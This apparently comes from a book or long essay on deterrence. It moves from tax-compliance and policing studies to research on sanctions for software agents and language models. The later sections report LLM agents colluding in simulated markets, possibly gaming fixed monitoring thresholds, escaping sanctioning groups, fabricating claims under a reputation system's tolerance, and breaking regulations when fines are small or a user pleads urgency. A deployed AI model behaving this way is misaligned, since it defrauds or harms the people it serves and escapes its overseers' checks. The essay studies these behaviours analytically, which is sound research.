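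The following year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters saying they had a 50 or 100 percent chance of being audited. The letters raised self-reported income, and the higher probability raised it more. Being audited the year before also made people report more.

Chile's tax authority wrote to more than 100,000 randomly selected firms about an increased chance of an audit, and their payments of value-added tax rose at once. The letters had much less effect on sales between firms, which leave a paper trail with the buyer, than on sales to consumers, which don't. The paper trail was presumably already deterring evasion.

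In Costa Rica, emails to firms that had not filed a tax return tripled the rate of filing. The emails worked better when they listed examples of what other parties had reported about the firm. An authority can thus raise the perceived risk of detection without inspecting anybody, by showing that it already has the information.

Contact with the authority can also lower the perceived risk. Beer and colleagues found that American taxpayers generally reported their income much more fully after an audit in person, but that audits by mail sometimes made compliance worse. Perhaps taxpayers who receive a letter about a single deduction learn how little the authority intends to examine. That would resemble the first explanation of the Haifa fine, in which people learned from a mild sanction that they had little to fear.

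Across randomised trials, letters that mention audits and penalties raise the probability of compliance by an average of only 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more than other kinds of letter. This may be an overestimate, because researchers are more likely to report trials that worked, and the effects probably don't last. Letters that appeal to taxpayers' morals have no effect on average. Moral motives may still matter, since the church-tax payers plainly had some, but it seems hard to create them with a letter.

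### Certainty and severity

Studying crime is harder because, as Tsebelis points out, policing depends on what offenders do. If a city hires more police when thefts rise, police may appear in the data to cause theft. Researchers therefore look for police deployments made for reasons unrelated to the crime they are studying.

After terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government put police guards outside every Jewish institution. In *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky report that car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75 percent, with no noticeable change a block or two away. Penalties for car theft had not changed, and thieves presumably wanted to avoid prison as much as before.

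David Lee and Justin McCrary studied the effect of severity by using the fact that Florida courts treat offenders much more harshly from their eighteenth birthday. If young people responded strongly to the size of the penalty, offending should have dropped abruptly at that age, but it fell only slightly.

Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) also concludes, from a much larger body of research, that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment, and that making long prison sentences longer has little further effect. Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) similarly finds considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but much less evidence that it responds to harsher sanctions. A Canadian study by Varma and Doob (1998) suggests that tax evasion, too, depends more on people's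 perceived chance of being caught than on the penalties they expect.

If offenders respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence, Becker's model implies that they like risk. A simpler possibility is that they care less about the distant future. If somebody gives each further year in prison 20 percent less weight than the year before, doubling a sentence from 10 to 20 years makes it only about 11 percent worse to that person, because the extra years are so far away. Doubling the chance of being caught still doubles the expected loss. Many offenders also don't know what the penalties are, and a penalty they have never heard of can't deter them.

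This evidence has limits as a test of whether the desire to avoid sanctions is enough. A police officer outside a building may stop a theft by being in the way, as a metro gate would, rather than by making the thief fear a sanction. Most studies of severity concern punishments that are already heavy, so they don't show that doubling a fine of 10 shekels would make no difference. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have made the parents arrive on time.

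### Legitimacy

Most people don't steal cars, even where there are few police. The psychologist Tom Tyler thinks this is partly because they regard the law as legitimate, meaning they believe the authorities are entitled to be obeyed. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago and spoke to about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who considered the police and the courts legitimate reported breaking the law less. Legitimacy predicted their answers better than the perceived risk of being caught, and personal morality predicted them better still.

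Later surveys have mostly supported Tyler. A meta-analysis of 64 studies by Walters and Bolger (2019) found that people who see the authorities as legitimate tend to comply more. But many of these studies rely on people's reports of their own conduct, and somebody who wants to appear respectable may claim both to respect the police and to drive slowly. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a driver with five speeding tickets has a motive to think badly of the police. Nagin and Telep (2017) reviewed the evidence and concluded that it doesn't establish that fairer treatment by the authorities makes people obey the law. Combining many such surveys gives a more precise estimate of the association but doesn't show what causes it.

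The church-tax experiment avoids some of these difficulties because it uses observed payments, but it can't show whether people paid because they thought the church legitimate. Audit threats affected only those who had been evading, which supports a related finding by Kroneberg and colleagues (2010) on shoplifting and tax fraud. They found that only people without strong moral norms against these offences took the incentives into account.

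### Adding a sanction to other motives

If sanctions mainly influence people who wouldn't otherwise comply, their benefit depends on how many such people there are. Suppose a sanction persuades 10 percent of violators to comply but leads some of those who already complied to stop. In a church with 1,000 members, of whom 209 pay in full without enforcement, 79 evaders would start paying. The sanction would do more harm than good only if at least 38 percent of the original payers stopped. On a railway where 850 of every 1,000 passengers would buy tickets without fines, only 15 more would start buying them, and losing about 2 percent of the original buyers would cancel the benefit.

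A weak sanction is therefore riskier where most people already comply, as they did in Haifa, but it doesn't always fail in such places. In Asnières, parents were late for only about 0.6 percent of pickups before the fine, and lateness still fell after it was introduced.

These results apply only partly to artificial agents. A program that simply subtracts a penalty from its reward has no sense of obligation that a fine could crowd out, unless its designers gave it one. For the same reason, nobody can count on a fifth of such programs to pay an unenforced tax.

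The results that depend on information and incentives should carry over more easily to software agents. Gneezy and Rustichini's formal model assumes perfectly rational and selfish parents, so any agent that infers an authority's limits from what the authority does could respond to a mild sanction by breaking the rule more often. An agent that maximises its earnings would find the 11-euro payment at least as quickly as the Bavarians did. But a designer can often make detection nearly certain by having other programs report what an agent does, as Danish employers report wages.

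Danish taxpayers, however, can't easily take on a new identity. The owner of a software agent that has accumulated penalties may be able to delete it and register a new one the same day. The penalties then deter only if the system can trace the new agent to its owner.

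## Software agents and language models placed under sanctions

The desire not to be sanctioned corresponds to something different in different kinds of agent. An owner who deletes a penalised agent and registers a new one minds the penalty, but the agent itself may not. A conventionally programmed agent is averse to sanctions only if someone programmed it to be. A language model usually encounters a fine only as text in its prompt.

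### How a programmed agent processes norms and sanctions

Many programmed agents with beliefs, desires and intentions respond to events by selecting a suitable plan from a library. In *Nu-BDI*, Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the standard software for running these agents has no mechanism for norms, so designers must hard-code any influence norms should have. Their extension checks plans against the norms in force and lets the agent break a norm if it couldn't otherwise reach its goal. These norms carry no sanctions; the agent prefers compliant plans because its program favours them, much like the social agent in the BOID architecture.

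Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, present a programming language, NPL(s), that does include sanctions. A program in this language contains facts, norms and sanction rules. Each norm has a condition that activates it and, typically, an obligation with a deadline. Sanction rules are separate, so several norms can share one, and a rule can allow for circumstances. In an example with two agents called Alice and Bob, the program works as follows:

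1. A norm gives Alice 3 seconds to bring about a certain state of affairs, and Alice fails.
2. The failure triggers a sanction rule that exempts agents in an emergency. Alice isn't in one, so the interpreter (the software that runs the program) records a fine of 20.
3. This record activates a second norm, which gives Bob 2 seconds to collect the fine, multiplied by a surcharge of 10.
4. If Bob fails to collect the 200, the interpreter records that Bob should leave the system.

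The interpreter only records sanctions, so another agent or the surrounding system has to carry them out. The program specifies what counts as a violation and what should follow, but it contains nothing that corresponds to the last clause of Boella and van der Torre's definition, that the agent desires not to be sanctioned. Whether Alice would rather not pay depends on her own code, which somebody else may have written.

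Yan and colleagues base their agents on the sanctioning process that Nardin and colleagues proposed, which uses five capabilities. A detector identifies actions that the norms regulate. An evaluator judges whether those actions comply and decides which sanction, if any, to apply. An executor applies the sanction, a controller checks whether it worked, and a legislator revises the norms and sanctions accordingly. One store holds the norms and sanctions, and another holds the history of past sanctions and their outcomes.

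The controller matters most for a designer who doesn't know what the agents want, because it lets the designer try a sanction, see whether behaviour changes and try another. However, Yan and colleagues leave the controller and the legislator out of their case study, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt and other liquids. One agent estimates how fast liquid flows through a valve. If a bottle comes out too full or too empty and this agent's record is poor, the agent in charge of the filling station orders it to adjust its estimate. After three consecutive failures, the station's agent orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the plant can stop sending orders to that station or call a technician.

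Adjusting the estimate should make the next bottle more accurate whether or not the valve agent wants to avoid the correction. Yan and colleagues call this adjustment a sanction, but it works more like a repair, and it relies on the valve agent's obedience. They have not yet tested the design in the real plant.

Other designers rely on agents to weigh the sanction. In *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) imagine self-driving cars on a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour and a fine of 10,000 euros. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit takes 40. One remedy is to cut the fine to 5 euros so that more cars speed. This works only on cars that compare the fine with the time they would save. A car programmed to give speed limits priority would still take 40 minutes.

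### Which sanctions can affect software

In an open system, the designer can't inspect the agents' programs. Fornara and Colombetti acknowledge that the system may have no information about how a misbehaving agent values each outcome. They still expect sanctions to deter the agent by causing it a loss, because they assume that agents can reason about sanctions. A simple script that bids in every auction can't do this. If the auction house fines it, the script will keep bidding until its account is empty or its owner notices, so the fine may eventually work, but only by influencing the owner.

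Fornara and Colombetti list sanctions that seem better suited to software. The system can lower an agent's reputation, withdraw its permission to do certain things, change its role or expel it. Losing permissions or access limits the harm an agent can do even if it is not averse to the loss. For example, an expelled script can no longer bid. A fine can fail because the violator doesn't pay, in which case Fornara and Colombetti's model classes the violation as "irrecoverable".

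A bad reputation harms an agent only if others act on it. Nardin and colleagues call reputation an indirect sanction because others need only consider the violator's record before dealing with it. In their example, an energy broker wants to replace a supplier that fails to deliver, but no other supplier in the region is large enough. The broker can only rely on its contract and perhaps sue. Reputation also depends on honest reports, which self-interested agents have little reason to provide.

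Agents can also exploit the tolerance that a reputation system needs. Customers sometimes complain about honest sellers, so a marketplace has to forgive some complaints. Suppose that 5 percent of honest sales and 80 percent of fabricated claims lead to complaints, and that the marketplace tolerates a complaint rate of up to 7.5 percent. A seller that fabricates a share f of its claims has a complaint rate of 0.05 + 0.75f, so it can fabricate about 3 percent of them without penalty. If only 30 percent of fabricated claims lead to complaints, it can fabricate 10 percent.

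*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) gives the general formula for this limit and tests language models in the seller's position. The researchers instructed one model to exploit the tolerance, but it couldn't find the right level. It fabricated far too often, at rates of 0.47 to 0.77, and its reputation collapsed. An agent can therefore try to avoid a sanction, know roughly how it works and still incur it. The harm was greater under a system that reacted only when complaints crossed a threshold, because the seller could keep selling between alarms.

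If an agent can return under a new identity, no sanction can hurt it more than starting again would. Suppose a newcomer to a marketplace earns 5 euros a day less than an established seller for its first 30 days, and registration is free. Losing its reputation costs a seller at most 150 euros, so a fraud that earns 200 euros is profitable however severe the official penalty. The marketplace could demand a deposit or treat newcomers worse, but either would also burden honest newcomers. It could also tie each agent to a lasting identity. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite a proposal to do this with cryptographic keys, but they also report that changing identities remain an open problem in controlling collusion.

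### Three explanations of a language model's compliance

A language model's motives are harder to identify than a programmed agent's because nobody writes a ranking of motives into the model. When a model complies with a norm that carries a sanction, it may be responding to the expected penalty, following the instruction that states the norm, or doing what its training would have led it to do anyway. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

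| Change | If it responds to the penalty | If it follows the instruction | If training made it act that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty rises and the wording stays the same | Complies more | No change | No change |
| The rule becomes a remark instead of a command, with the same penalty | No change | Complies less | No change |
| The rule and the penalty both disappear | Stops | Stops | Acts as before |

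The explanations overlap, because models also learn to follow instructions in training. A penalty may affect a model's behaviour only because its prompt gives it the goal of earning or saving money. The table therefore uses "training" narrowly, to mean a trained tendency towards the particular behaviour the norm requires.

### Language models that can punish one another

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran 15-round public goods games, each played by seven copies of a model. In each round, every agent first chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's project. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the sanctioning group, an agent could then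 spend 1 token to add 1 token to another member's total or remove 3 from it. The prompts explained the rules without suggesting a goal or an appropriate contribution.

The table shows averages over five runs for some of the models. The last two are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Contribution out of 20 | Share of choices in favour of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
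|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

In the original experiment, people contributed 18.3 tokens and punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Llama contributed about as much but hardly ever punished anyone.

Deterrence doesn't seem to explain Llama's contributions. In a group of seven, an agent earns about 15.4 more by keeping all 20 tokens than by contributing them, so six punishment tokens would be needed to cancel the gain. In a further run, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced the effect of a punishment token from 3 to 1, which raised the number needed to 16. Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens. Since the prompt didn't ask for contributions, a tendency from training is the most likely explanation, although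 Llama's stated reasons also include the prospect of rewards. Each of these further tests was a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in the first round and contributed 10 tokens, but punishments from other members left it with a loss of about 10.7. It then moved to the group without sanctions, where it contributed nothing and gave that loss as its reason for staying. A model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its behaviour, but this agent did avoid further sanctions by leaving the group that imposed them. When agents can choose which rules to live under, an aversion to sanctions may lead them to escape the norm rather than comply with it.

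In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran Herrmann and colleagues' version of the game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The option to punish had no effect on cooperation, and the models punished contributors, much like the antisocial punishers in some of the human groups. Without punishment, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the human data Teo used for comparison, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Announcing the final round made almost no difference to them.

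Teo concludes that these models recall a typical level of cooperation for the kind of game they are playing and don't revise it as the game goes on. If so, a punishment in round three can do little to change what they contribute in round four. Teo also compared models before and after instruction-following training. The trained versions contributed more in the first round, and no other setting had as large an effect, which is fairly direct evidence for the training explanation.

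However, even the largest of these models was small, and Teo cites work in which stronger models do stop cooperating in a final round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025 with models that newer ones have since replaced. More capable models may well respond more to penalties.

### Written prohibitions and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions in a simulated market where two language models act as profit-maximising firms. Each firm decides how much to produce of two goods, and the price of a good falls as total output rises. The firms can collude without communicating if each specialises in one good and leaves the other to its rival. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, paired with themselves and with each other, and ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions.

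One condition had no rules, and another had a fixed prohibition of collusion in the prompt. In the third, a program monitored the firms for signs of collusion and issued warnings, fines and temporary suspensions. Fines began at 35 percent of a firm's profit for the round and could rise to 100 percent. The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and dominated their markets compared with competitive firms.

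| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Simulations with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition made little difference on average, but its effect varied between models. It lowered the rating from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played against itself, and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the rating for every pairing.

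Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues interpret this as deterrence and state a version of Becker's condition, with the extra profit from colluding as the gain. If detection is certain, a 35 percent fine satisfies the condition as long as competing firms would earn at least 65 percent of what colluding firms earn. But the firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their current status, the penalties and advice on how to recover. The experiment can't show whether the fines or the repeated, specific instructions changed their behaviour. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would help separate the two effects.

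The threat alone also rarely prevented every violation. The enforcement program acted in 81 of the 90 simulations and imposed 427 fines in total.

The program looked for specialisation and market dominance, the same things the collusion rating measures, so firms could have learned to avoid the signs of collusion while keeping some of its benefits, like the Bavarian taxpayers who paid just enough to escape a check. Profits fell by only 16 percent, and the fines themselves may account for part of that. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game the fixed thresholds.

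### When a small fine reduces compliance

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, used the most informative of these designs because they varied the wording of a rule and the penalty separately. They tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to watch costs and delivery times. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200, while the cheapest without one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

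The prompt presented the regulation as a command, as a neutral statement that it existed, or as explicitly optional. It also either mentioned no penalty or included one of three fines: $2,400 with an unlikely audit, $4,800 with a possible audit, or $7,200 with a likely audit. Choosing the uncertified supplier saved $2,400, so the smallest fine could deter a company that considered only its expected costs only if an audit were certain. The largest could deter it if the chance of an audit was above one third.

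The table shows how often some of the models chose a certified supplier.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral statement, no fine mentioned | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |

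Ten of the twelve models always obeyed the command when the prompt mentioned no fine. This seems to conflict with the weak effect of the written prohibition in the simulated market. The results may differ because the purchasing rule determines a single choice, whereas firms can drift into collusion over many rounds without making any one decision that clearly violates the prohibition.

Gemini's behaviour depended on both the penalty and the instruction. Adding a small fine to a command changed how often it complied, which would not have happened if it only followed instructions. It also complied when the prompt mentioned no penalty, so expected penalties cannot have been its only reason. With the large fine, it complied every time when the rule was a command but only 18 percent of the time when the rule was optional. GPT-OSS complied almost regardless of wording or penalty, which fits a trained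 tendency to treat regulations as binding. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so differences of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance.

Okamoto and colleagues compare the effect of the small fine to that of the fines at day-care centres in Haifa, and argue that a stated penalty turns a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits. A second explanation of the Haifa result also applies here. When the prompt mentions no penalty, a model may assume that breaking environmental law could be expensive, and then lower its estimate when the prompt states a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit. A prompt that ruled out any penalty would help to distinguish the two explanations. Varying the fine and the chance of an audit separately would also help, since Okamoto and colleagues always raised them together.

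Even the models that reacted most to small fines did not consistently choose suppliers by expected cost. When the prompt included a board policy of putting cost first, Kimi, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok, Gemini and Gemma chose certified suppliers at most 4 percent of the time, however large the fine. Yet the certified supplier should be cheaper when an audit is likely and the fine is $7,200. These models may be responding more to hints about the company's priorities than to the expected penalty.

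News about enforcement had a large effect on some models. With the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8 percent to 92 percent when the prompt added that another company had been fined. The increase has more than one possible explanation, because the news makes a fine seem more likely and also suggests that the authorities take the rule seriously.

Models that usually obeyed the rule could also break it when a request conflicted with it. With the same wording and fine, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. Across the study, the models mentioned the rule in 96 percent of the violations that the researchers classified, so they seldom overlooked it.

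In this experiment the company would pay the fine, and the model would lose nothing. If the model tries to avoid the fine, it is probably because its instructions are to save the company money. An owner who wanted an agent to ignore fines might only have to change those instructions.
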